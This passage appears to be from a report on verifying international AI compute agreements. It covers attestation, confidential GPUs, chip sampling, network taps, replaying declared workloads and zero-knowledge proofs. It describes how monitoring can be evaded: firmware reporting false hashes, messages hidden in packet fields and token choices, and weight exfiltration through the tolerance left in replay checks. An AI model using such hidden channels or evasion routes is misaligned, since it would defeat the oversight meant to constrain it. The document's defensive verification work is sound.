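*r* ← H(*r* ‖ H(*x*))

Here *r* is the register's value, *x* is the code about to run, H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every piece of code and on the order in which they loaded. If the operator inserts an extra program between the bootloader and the kernel, the final value changes, and no program that loads later can change it back.

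In remote attestation, the auditor sends the machine a nonce, which is a new random number. The machine returns a report with the register values, the firmware versions and the nonce, signed with a private attestation key. The nonce stops the operator from resending an old report. To check the signature, the auditor follows a chain of certificates in which the vendor's root key certifies a key inside the chip, and that key certifies the attestation key. The auditor then compares the hashes in the report with the ones it expects.

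| Component | What hashes it | Where the auditor gets the expected hash |
|---|---|---|
| First boot code, in read-only memory | Normally nothing | The vendor's disclosure, if there is one |
| Server firmware | The first boot code | Usually the vendor, because most of the source is closed |
| Bootloader and kernel | The stage before each | A rebuild from source |
| Serving program and its settings | A small startup program | A rebuild from source and a list of approved settings |
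| GPU firmware | Trusted hardware inside the GPU | The GPU's vendor |
| Model weights | The startup program or the serving program | The approved weights file |

Baker and colleagues note that the vendor might be able to transfer its power to approve software to the auditor. The machines would then start only system software that the auditor had signed.

### What the hashes leave out

Gloria Z thinks that incomplete measurement is perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail. Many programs behave differently depending on settings outside the program file, such as environment variables and command-line options. If the machine doesn't hash these settings, a program with an approved hash can behave in ways the auditor never examined. The security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised this weakness when it audited WhatsApp's design for a private AI service. Tinfoil, which sells private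 access to AI models, deals with it by hashing a configuration file too. A small program that runs at startup then enforces what the file specifies.

Hashing the weights carelessly creates a similar problem. Operators often convert weights to less precise numbers to save memory when loading them. If the software hashes the weights before this conversion, or doesn't specify the order of the values, two models that behave quite differently could have the same hash, even if the hash function works correctly.

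A report also describes the machine only as it was at launch. A flaw in the kernel could let someone replace a library or change a setting afterwards. Designers reduce this risk by leaving out whatever the service doesn't need, such as remote login and tools for installing packages. When a vendor fixes a firmware flaw, the auditor should stop accepting reports from machines that still run the old version.

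### Confidential computing on AI chips

Confidential computing is designed to let cloud customers run software on a computer whose owner cannot read their data. AMD and Intel server processors can encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys that no software can read, so the hypervisor handles only encrypted data. The processor also measures the virtual machine's contents at launch and signs a report of the measurement. This kind of protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE).

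Large AI models also need GPUs, which have their own memory and firmware. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode in which trusted hardware on the chip measures the GPU's firmware. A key unique to the chip supports a separate report. The processor and GPU encrypt the data that passes between them. The virtual machine's startup program should request the GPU's report and can send it to the auditor with the virtual machine's own report. NVIDIA says its newer Blackwell chips also protect traffic between GPUs, which matters because the largest models run on many GPUs at once.

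Google, Huawei and Graphcore have built or announced versions for their own AI chips, according to Baker and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute has used existing versions in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety evaluations that kept each side's material confidential. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil have designed private AI services around protected virtual machines. A user's app checks the service's report before sending any data, and an auditor could make a similar check without reading anyone's conversations.

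But a report on one virtual machine doesn't cover the others on the same server. The operator could run an approved service in one and something else in another. Gloria Z estimates how much computation this might hide in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator diverts 1% of that capacity, it gets 10¹⁷ operations a second and reaches a total of 10²⁴ in about 116 days. That total is the stricter of the training thresholds in MIRI's proposed treaty.

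Baker and colleagues' design would run auditor-approved system software beneath all other software on the machine. For each job, the operator would declare whether it was training or inference and where in memory the weights and data were. The system software would check the declaration and sign a certificate. It would also keep a certificate count in storage that the operator couldn't reset, so the auditor would notice if one was missing. To prevent the operator from adding unmonitored chips to a cluster, each chip would check that the others were running the same software.

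Cloud customers use confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the hypervisor, but an auditor does have to trust it, because it controls what else the machine runs. Existing confidential services therefore provide only part of what a workload certificate requires. Baker and colleagues' design also depends on software that can determine whether an operator's declaration is true, and nobody has yet shown how to do this reliably when the operator is trying to disguise the work.

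### Firmware that reports on itself

Measured boot depends on the code that runs first, because no earlier program checks it. Baker and colleagues compare the problem to Thompson's compiler. Altered firmware could report the hash of the clean version, and the auditor would receive a correctly signed report with the expected values.

Diverse double-compiling works by leaving the suspect compiler out of the test. The auditor can't do the same with the boot code, because the check is meant to find out what code is inside the operator's chips.

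Baker and colleagues mainly suggest reading the memory that stores the firmware without relying on the chip to report what that memory contains. This means opening the chip and scanning it layer by layer, as they propose for checking circuits. Ideally, the auditor would need to do this only for the first boot code. If that code is clean, it will hash the next stage correctly, and ordinary attestation can cover the rest. They expect attestation to catch less sophisticated changes even without scanning.

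Opening a chip destroys it, so the auditor would have to take a sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips contain altered code and the auditor opens *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of chips are altered, an auditor who opens 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. At Baker and colleagues' price of $30,000 for an H100, those 300 chips would cost $9 million, which is affordable for a cluster of 100,000 chips that would cost $3 billion. The operator must have no influence over which chips the auditor opens.

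The work could be slow, because a modern chip has up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest opening many chips at once and taking each down to a different layer, or scanning only the part that handles security. The first option uses far more chips, because if an alteration is visible in only one layer, the auditor would need 300 chips for that layer alone to have the same chance of finding it.

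The auditor also needs to know what the circuits should look like. Engineers describe a chip in a hardware description language, and design tools turn the description into a physical layout, much as a compiler turns source code into a binary. The auditor could run the tools again and compare the two layouts, as in a reproducible build. But the auditor would have to trust the tools, which may not give the same layout twice and can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design. Specialists can instead reconstruct a circuit from the scans, as the industry already does to investigate failures and settle patent disputes.

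To check the firmware, the auditor needs reliable reference measurements, the hashes that a compliant machine should report, which vendors normally supply. If the auditor doesn't trust the vendor, Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor and operator produce the measurements together, by simulating a compliant startup on a system that keeps the operator's code secret. Both sides would first need to trust that system, which could perhaps be a small computer that both had inspected. Even then, the auditor couldn't tell from a matching hash what closed firmware does.

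The firmware also has to stay in place between inspections. Owners can often turn secure boot off. Baker and colleagues suggest a firmware update that removes this option, although vendors' past attempts at this have left exploitable flaws. Future chips could include a counter that rises whenever they run without properly signed firmware. The auditor could also demand reports at random times with very short deadlines, but this may not work if the cluster has no outside connection. Electricity meters could help show that the machines had run without interruption.

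### When the vendor is on the operator's side

In a domestic audit, the vendor's signatures are useful evidence because the operator can't make them. If the vendor is helping the operator, it could use its signatures to deceive the auditor, for example by signing firmware that reports false hashes. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify a chip's key could, in principle, produce a valid report about any software without having a chip.

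Baker and colleagues think the auditor would need to revoke the vendor's authority to sign firmware, so that the old key no longer worked. Many cryptographic systems already support revocation. Someone would still need a new key to sign security updates. If the auditor alone held it, a rival government could block repairs to the operator's machines or install its own firmware. The agreement could instead require signatures from both governments. Then neither could change the firmware alone, but a dispute could leave a known flaw unfixed.

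Even if the firmware-signing key were replaced, vendors might still have copies of the keys they put inside the chips during manufacture. One possible remedy is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Nobody has to insert the key, so the vendor has no reason to hold a copy. The auditor would still have to confirm that the circuit worked as described, which could mean opening chips again. Gloria Z regards vendor control of the keys as the biggest unanswered question about using TEEs to verify an agreement.

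A scan can show that a chip matches its declared design, but a deceptive vendor could have put a backdoor in the design itself, so somebody has to examine that too. The vendor might also give false figures for the chip's speed, which would make any accounting of its use unreliable. Baker and colleagues propose checking those figures against devices whose speed the auditor already knows.

### Broken protections and vendors' responses

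Researchers have repeatedly defeated protections of this kind in products already on sale. In 2024, the security company Binarly reported that hundreds of computer models trusted a test key whose private half had leaked. Anyone with the private half could bypass secure boot on those machines. Several manufacturers issued updates to replace the key. In 2025, Google researchers disclosed a flaw that let someone with administrator access load processor updates that AMD hadn't signed. AMD fixed the flaw and changed its attestation so that customers could check whether a machine had the fix.

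In October 2025, academic researchers showed that a person with physical access to a server could forge valid attestation reports for current Intel and AMD processors. This also undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing, which relies on those processors. Intel and AMD responded that such physical attacks were outside the scope of their products' protections. That may be reasonable for a cloud customer whose provider secures its buildings, but a workload auditor has to consider attacks by the operator, who controls physical access to the servers.

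In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reported that AI models at both companies had independently found a critical flaw in UEFI firmware that lets attackers bypass secure boot. Vendors were still rolling out updates. Such models could help auditors, since they can evidently find flaws that people have missed for years. But a hostile state can use them too, and it might keep the flaws it finds secret.

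Baker and colleagues call the overall record "mixed at best". They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. (A root of trust is the component where the chain of checks starts.) They also found that chip companies rarely hire the best academic laboratories to attack their products. There are signs of improvement, though. Bypassing an iPhone's secure boot was common in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones whose software is several years out of date.

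Gloria Z argues that the number of flaws doesn't prove the whole approach is broken, because any complicated system has bugs and testing by skilled attackers can gradually remove them. This is fair for flaws in software and updatable firmware, but less reassuring for flaws that vendors can't patch. Fixing those could mean replacing the chips, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

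### The December 2026 cryptography statements

Secure boot and attestation also depend on signatures that nobody can forge. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency and two other federal offices said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They assessed that the discoveries didn't pose an immediate and widespread threat.

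Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't remove them. They don't affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these methods in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

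NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. It was responding partly to research in which Anthropic reported theoretical weaknesses in two of the standards, including the signature method ML-DSA. Johnson (2026) reports in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* that an attack would almost certainly require a quantum computer and nearly unimaginable computing power. NIST also plans to retire older methods sooner.

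Neither government statement shows that anyone can forge a vendor's firmware signature today. The researchers haven't published the discoveries, so outsiders don't know which signature methods are at risk. The NSA also told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several unapproved methods, including some that companies widely use to sign software. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the NSA's guidance doesn't describe these methods as broken or weakened.

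Intel's attestation for protected virtual machines has used P-256, a common elliptic-curve signature method that has been the subject of much speculation. AMD and NVIDIA have used P-384, a larger elliptic-curve method. Google announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser would stop accepting certificate authorities' P-256 keys, but gave no reason. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) relays a comment by the security expert Bruce Schneier that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. Schneier didn't know the details, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

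Anyone who broke a vendor's signature method could sign firmware that the chips would accept as genuine. Issuing a new key wouldn't help, because the method itself would be unsafe. The vendor would have to change the method, and a chip whose first boot code can check only the old kind of signature might need replacing. Firmware signing and roots of trust are therefore among the NSA's top priorities for the move to post-quantum cryptography, according to Ishikiriyama (2026), in *The NSA Urges Faster PQC Migration*, a post for a company that sells cryptographic software. A US executive order sets a 2031 deadline for moving signatures on the most important systems, and AI chips installed now may still be running then. Before relying on a chip, auditors should ask whether it can switch to a new signature method.

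The auditor's hash comparisons should be safe. One of NIST's post-quantum signature standards relies entirely on hash functions such as SHA-256, and the companies say their findings don't affect those standards. Old attestation reports need more care, because someone who breaks a signature method in 2030 could forge a report dated 2027. Auditors can guard against this by having both sides record a hash of each report on the day it arrives.

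### Open roots of trust

If a vendor publishes the design of its root of trust, an auditor can compare a scanned chip with it. OpenTitan, an open project that Google helped found, publishes the circuits and boot software for a small security chip used in some Chromebooks. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started Caliptra, an open root of trust that designers can build into a larger data-centre chip. With either design, an auditor could read the source of the first boot code, rebuild it, and check the result against the contents of a scanned chip's read-only memory, which nobody can do independently when the boot code is closed.

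Baker and colleagues warn that the auditor must confirm that the root of trust is connected to the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy. A chip could contain a perfect copy of Caliptra that produced correct reports while another circuit controlled what the chip ran. Scanning the open component wouldn't reveal this, so the auditor would also have to trace its connections to the main processors, memory and firmware, which are usually part of the vendor's secret design.

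Even with an open root of trust, the manufacturer still certifies each chip, so a vendor that wanted to help the operator could certify false keys as easily as with a closed one. Publishing the design would still make deception harder, because an altered chip would differ from a design that anyone could study. Gloria Z is optimistic that more of the industry will adopt open designs, since parties that distrust each other have often ended up sharing open security software, such as the Linux kernel.

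### Today's chips or new ones

Gloria Z and the American think tank IFP both want hardware to do much of the verification but disagree about whether the market will provide it. Gloria Z argues that companies already have a reason to build most of what an auditor needs, because customers will pay for AI services that can prove they keep data private. Auditors could add their own checks to those services without exposing users' conversations.

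IFP thinks companies are unlikely to develop the necessary hardware on their own, and certainly not in time for the data centres they will build over the next few years. It proposes a three-year public research programme costing about $30 million. The programme would develop a "guarantee processor", a separate processor that sits in the AI chip's data path, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. The processor could measure how much computing a training run used, or block a run that exceeded a limit. Opening the enclosure would erase the secrets stored inside and disable the chip.

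The commercial argument is convincing for protection against a dishonest cloud employee. It is weaker against a government, as Gloria Z concedes, because a company gains little from securing its service against such an extreme adversary. Private services also don't need to account for every other job on the chip, so customers have no reason to pay for that. IFP's guarantee processor would address that gap, since data would have to pass through it whichever virtual machine was running.

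IFP says its design wouldn't require trust in the rest of the hardware, but the auditor would still have to trust the guarantee processor, its firmware and its connection to the AI chip. These are the same problems in a smaller, more open device. The design also needs a secure way to update the firmware, so the two sides would have to agree on who could sign updates. An operator might reasonably fear that a fault, or a rival with the right key, could disable its chips. The $30 million would pay for a prototype, not for putting the processor into millions of chips.

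For a domestic regulator, existing confidential computing is worth using now, because the vendor can vouch for its chips and inspectors can watch for physical tampering, but a government auditing a rival can't safely rely on it for the whole certificate. Baker and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to using the same chip to run the AI model and to check what is running, because each security improvement may then delay or slow down an expensive product. They suggest separate verification devices could avoid this conflict, since their designers could put security ahead of speed.

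## Re-running samples and recording traffic instead of trusting the operator's tools

An auditor can avoid many of these problems by treating the operator's compilers, drivers, firmware and chips as untrusted. The auditor records everything that enters and leaves the machines, then re-runs a random sample of the declared work on other machines and compares the outputs. Scher and Thiergart list partial re-running as one way to account for a cluster's chip time. Cankaya has published a detailed design of this approach for rival states, and advises researchers to put much less effort into building advanced chips that both states could trust.

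### Recording the traffic

In Cankaya's design, the operator groups its AI chips into units of perhaps a few hundred, which can communicate with the outside only through monitored fibre-optic links. A network tap on each link copies the traffic and computes a hash of each group of packets. The operator keeps the traffic and a list of which hashes belong to which job. The auditor receives only the hashes, which stop the operator from altering the traffic later.

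According to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, traffic records could help show that only approved models serve users, that no unreported training is happening, and that safety evaluations tested the real model rather than a decoy. The method suits inference because prompts and replies are small. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data, so the monitored boundary might have to enclose the whole cluster. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's outside links would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price.

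The tap handles the operator's secrets, so the operator needs to know that it sends out only hashes. A passive splitter, made by fusing glass fibres, gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, so the operator can recompute the hashes. Both sides can inspect the splitter under a microscope, and it contains no electronics that could misbehave.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) specifies a gateway that also removes messages hidden in the traffic. Network packets have fields that the sender can fill in freely. For example, a sender who chooses between two port numbers for each connection can send one hidden bit each time, or about 10 MB a day at 1,000 connections a second. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers. To generate these numbers, the operator and auditor each commit to a value before seeing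 the other's, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a message too.

For a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the service sends every token (a word or piece of a word) in a separate packet with about 200 bytes of packaging.

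Hashing such small packets would also endanger users' privacy, because an auditor could try every likely token until one produced the right hash. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialised chip could guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing many packets together.

The gateway is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated it in Python, where it ran at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. They argue that commercial network equipment already does most of the individual tasks at full speed, and that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Amodo has gone further, with a single-rack pilot on real hardware.

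### How many computations to replay

After the hashes arrive, the auditor picks some at random. The operator takes the matching traffic into a sealed environment inside its own data centre, along with the model's weights and a record of how the cluster ran the job. Machines in the sealed environment check the traffic against the hashes, re-run the job and compare the result with the recorded output. They also check whether the job followed the rules, for example whether it used a model on the approved list.

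If the operator can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. If re-running a sample gives a different output, the cause might only be a technical fault, so the two sides would follow the investigation procedure they had agreed on in advance.

Suppose the auditor replays a share *s* of the recorded computations, and *n* of them were something other than what the operator declared. The chance that all *n* escape is

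(1 − *s*)ⁿ

An auditor who replays one computation in a thousand has about a 37% chance of missing all of 1,000 false declarations and about a 5% chance of missing all of 3,000. With 10,000, the chance is less than one in 20,000.

A few thousand computations are negligible next to a training run. For a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, at about two operations per weight, a 10,000-token job takes 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. MIRI's proposed treaty sets a threshold of 10²⁴ operations. An operator that split a training run of that size into 10,000-token jobs would have to declare 500 million of them falsely. Even if the auditor replayed only one job in 100 million, the chance that it replayed none of the false ones would be about 0.7%.

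The auditor can instead fix the number of checks, as when opening a sample of chips. Cankaya shows that if 3,000 checks find no false records, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the records are false, whatever the size of the cluster. But 0.1% of a very large cluster's records could still cover a lot of computing, so the auditor of a larger cluster may want more checks.

These figures assume that the operator can't predict or influence the choice of sample, which is why the auditor chooses it after receiving the hashes. They also assume that a replay always reproduces the recorded output if the operator's declaration is true and never does if it is false.

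The records must also be complete. A hidden radio transmitter or a signal sent along a power cable would bypass the taps, so guards and inspectors have to control who and what enters the building. Cankaya thinks limiting such hidden channels to less than a few kilobits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them.

Even complete traffic records don't directly show what happens inside the boundary. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their gateway prevents the results of hidden work from leaving but doesn't prevent the work itself. The auditor can partly check for such work by using the replays to estimate how busy the declared jobs kept the chips. If those jobs used nearly all the available capacity, little was left for hidden work.

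### Limiting the data and computing behind each output

A matching replay shows that a program produced an output, but the program might have been training a model. To rule that out, the auditor could read the program, which means trusting the tools that compiled it, or limit what any program can do.

Reuter and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*. The operator first commits to a fixed set of weights and inference code. Every output must then be reproducible from those weights and that code, using a small amount of input data and limited computation. They argue that inference naturally meets these conditions and that training an advanced model cannot.

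Even a conversation of a million tokens takes up only about 2 MB, so it fits within a small limit. Reproducing the final weights of a model trained on a trillion tokens would take about a million times as much data and computing. Declaring every training step as a separate job wouldn't get around the limit, because each step's input would include the weights that the previous step produced. For one of the largest open models, the weights and the other values that training has to keep come to roughly 10 to 20 terabytes, at least five million times the size of the conversation.

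These limits apply whatever compiler the operator used, and Reuter and colleagues intend the auditor to check them without seeing confidential information. They argue that no training method could pass, even one designed to. This claim covers methods that nobody has invented yet, so an independent team should try to disprove it before a treaty relies on it.

The machines also mustn't keep weights from one job to the next. Cankaya describes a check in which the auditor fills a machine's memory with random data and then requests randomly chosen parts of it on a very short deadline. A machine that has replaced some of the data can't answer in time. He estimates that clearing a unit's working memory would take tens of minutes, and clearing its solid-state drives would take hours.

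Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes dropping replay. It would instead limit each group of 72 GPUs to one gigabit a second and send users' requests to groups at random. This would make it very inefficient for the groups to train a model together. The company estimates that training a model ten times larger than today's largest would need at least 350 times as many GPUs. An AI system produced the estimate, and nobody has built the design or tried to defeat it.

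Lucid Computing concedes that recomputation, done correctly, can give stronger guarantees, particularly against training smaller models. It mainly objects that recomputation would require complicated new security arrangements, give the auditor access to model weights, and fail when an honest operator's GPU calculations don't repeat exactly.

### Whether inference repeats exactly

GPU calculations are more repeatable than their reputation suggests. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran unmodified copies of vLLM and another common inference program on several types of NVIDIA GPU. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the GPU type, software versions, number format, division of the model among GPUs and batch size stayed the same. Different cards of the same type, rented from different companies, also gave identical results.

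While a service is running, normally only the batch size changes, which is the number of requests the GPUs process together. The operator can therefore make its work repeatable by also recording this number for each forward pass.

Cankaya found one exception, in kernels that add partial results in whatever order they arrive. The language model Qwen 3 8B gave varying results with one such kernel but identical results when he switched to a different kernel. He says these kernels have become rare, so an auditor could probably ban them without burdening operators much.

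*Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that turn text into lists of numbers for search. Repeated runs in PyTorch were identical, but the results changed slightly with the batch size. Another inference program gave different results on x86 and ARM processors.

An operator that doesn't want to record batch sizes can use kernels that give the same result at any batch size. In 2025 these kernels reduced server throughput by about 20%, but DeepSeek has since reported minimal overhead for the kernels behind its V4 models, according to Cankaya.

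Exact replay also gives the auditor some evidence about the operator's toolchain. In Cankaya's tests, major updates to NVIDIA's kernel libraries changed the model's intermediate values by 1% to 5%. An operator would probably fail the comparison if it secretly used a different library or a compiler that rearranged the arithmetic. But a compiler that added separate work without changing the declared arithmetic would pass.

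Training is harder to repeat. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that two training runs on the same machines produce different weights, because small differences in timing, rounding and the choice of kernels accumulate over millions of steps. Cankaya's design allows auditors to replay individual steps, but each replay would still need the same careful records.

### When one component doesn't repeat

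Besides running a model, many AI services now search the web, run programs and pass the results to other models. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) notes that if one stage of such a chain is unpredictable, comparing hashes rejects every honest re-run of that stage. It proposes accepting any result close enough to the original by a measure both sides fixed in advance.

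In many cases the operator can instead record whatever was unpredictable. A web search may return something different tomorrow, but if the search happens outside the monitored boundary, the tap has already recorded the answer on its way in, and the replay can use that recording. The model's random choice of words is repeatable if the operator records the seed, the number used to generate those choices. Recording tool results at the boundary requires operators to separate their models from the tools the models use, which Lucid Computing expects to be manageable for ordinary services but disruptive for research.

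Approximate comparison works well for some purposes. *DiFR* (2025) replays a model with the same seed and compares the chosen tokens. Within 300 tokens, it can reliably detect that a provider has compressed the model's weights to four bits each. Comparing only a model's internal values can be less reliable, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), because an operator could write any text and then calculate matching values.

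But any tolerance gives a dishonest operator room to hide messages in the choice of words. Using results from that paper, Cankaya and colleagues estimate the remaining capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, since it assumes the operator controls every reply, but it far exceeds any other leak they expect through the gateway. Exact replay would close this channel, which is a good reason to ask operators for detailed records.

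### The auditor's own machines and compilers

The auditor's replay machines also need chips, drivers and compilers. Cankaya proposes that a small, trusted device called an instructor control a fast, untrusted machine called an executor. The instructor sends the executor a job's inputs and compares the result with the output the operator claimed. It withholds the claimed output from the executor so that the executor can't fake a match.

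This wouldn't catch a fault that the executor shares with the operator's machines. If both used an altered ptxas that added the same backdoor to a model, both would give the same wrong answer. An auditor therefore needs to run at least some replays without any of the operator's tools.

Cankaya has built an emulator that could do this. It is written in C and Python, runs on an ordinary processor, and imitates how several types of NVIDIA GPU round their results. It reproduced a full forward pass through the small language model Qwen 3 4B, matching the GPU bit for bit. An auditor could compile the C code with a bootstrapped compiler and run the emulator without ptxas.

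The emulator depends on measurements from real NVIDIA chips, including a 4 GB table of one instruction's result for every possible input. Cankaya hasn't optimised it for speed, so an auditor might re-run most of the sample on GPUs and a small part of it on the emulator.

The auditor must also know which program to re-run. It approved source code, but the operator's cluster ran compiled kernels, and Baker and colleagues describe matching recorded kernels to their source as an unsolved problem. Recompiling the source with a different compiler might change the order of additions and therefore the results, so an honest operator could fail the comparison. If both sides use the same compiler, both must trust it, and the auditor must again rebuild compilers and check their output. The limits that Reuter and colleagues propose avoid this difficulty for a ban on training, but a rule that permits only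 approved programs still requires matching kernels to source.

The taps also depend on a toolchain. Cankaya and colleagues would build them from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer sets up after manufacture. A supplier would find it hard to sabotage a circuit it has never seen, but the auditor would still have to trust the design software that turns the circuit description into settings for the chip. The tap's job is simple enough that people could review the whole description, and Cankaya and colleagues suggest that devices from separate supply chains compute the same hashes and check each other.

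He recommends a similar arrangement for replay, with at least three sets of machines. The operator trusts one, the auditor another, and a third party the last. All three receive the same inputs inside sealed enclosures, and no result leaves until their outputs match. This protects both sides only if the machines don't share flaws, which is as hard to establish as the independence of two compilers. It is especially hard for fast GPUs, because few companies design them.

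A dishonest machine could also disagree on purpose, since the missing result would send the auditor one bit of information. Cankaya suggests agreeing on how many such faults to tolerate before starting an investigation.

### Simple processors in warhead inspections

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem when confirming that an object is a warhead, because its owner can't let them learn how the warhead works. Cankaya cites two systems that process secret radiation measurements and limit what inspectors see. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, and shows the inspectors only whether the object passed. TRIS uses custom hardware that performs one specific operation.

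Kütt and Glaser (2019) used old technology for the same purpose, building a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor found in early home computers. Like the makers of an old second compiler, the processor's designers could hardly have planned an attack on a device built decades later. The 6502 also has only a few thousand transistors, so people can examine it far more thoroughly than a modern chip.

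Such a processor could never run a large language model, but it could compare two hashes, which might be enough for a very simple instructor. The precedent for trusting anything larger is discouraging. Cankaya says arms-control researchers have failed in three decades to produce mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely simple custom chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

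### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed replay machines unnecessary. The operator would prove that a specific model, identified by a commitment such as a hash, gave a specific output. The auditor could check the proof on its own computer without learning the weights, and wouldn't need to trust the operator's compilers or chips for that output, because a faulty calculation would almost certainly not produce a valid proof.

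The proofs are still slow to generate. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single forward pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights, according to Cankaya. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* estimates that proofs for models of that generation take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token, and calls them impractical for services in everyday use.

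Cankaya notes that an auditor doesn't need a proof of every output. At zkLLM's speed, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If all those proofs were valid, the auditor could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests across a fleet of 200,000 GPUs broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, he expects the same assurance to take ten times as many GPUs, or 0.5% of the fleet. That share would be manageable, but the estimate extrapolates a long way from tests on a 13-billion-weight model.

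Most of these systems also work with whole numbers, so they don't reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly. A proof could in principle include Cankaya's emulation of the rounding, but nobody has established how much overhead that would add. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a survey from November, finds that memory capacity limits which workloads the systems can handle, and lists the need for number formats better suited to proofs as one of seven open problems.

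Some kinds of proof, including zk-STARKs, should withstand quantum computers but are larger than proofs based on older cryptography. Auditors should probably still prefer them, given the weaknesses that AI companies reported in December 2026.

A compiler also has to turn the AI model into the system of equations that the proof is about. If it leaves out a necessary equation, the operator may be able to prove something false. Researchers have found such errors in real proof systems. The auditor would have to check this compiler too, but it could be open source, and one careful review could serve every operator that used the same version.
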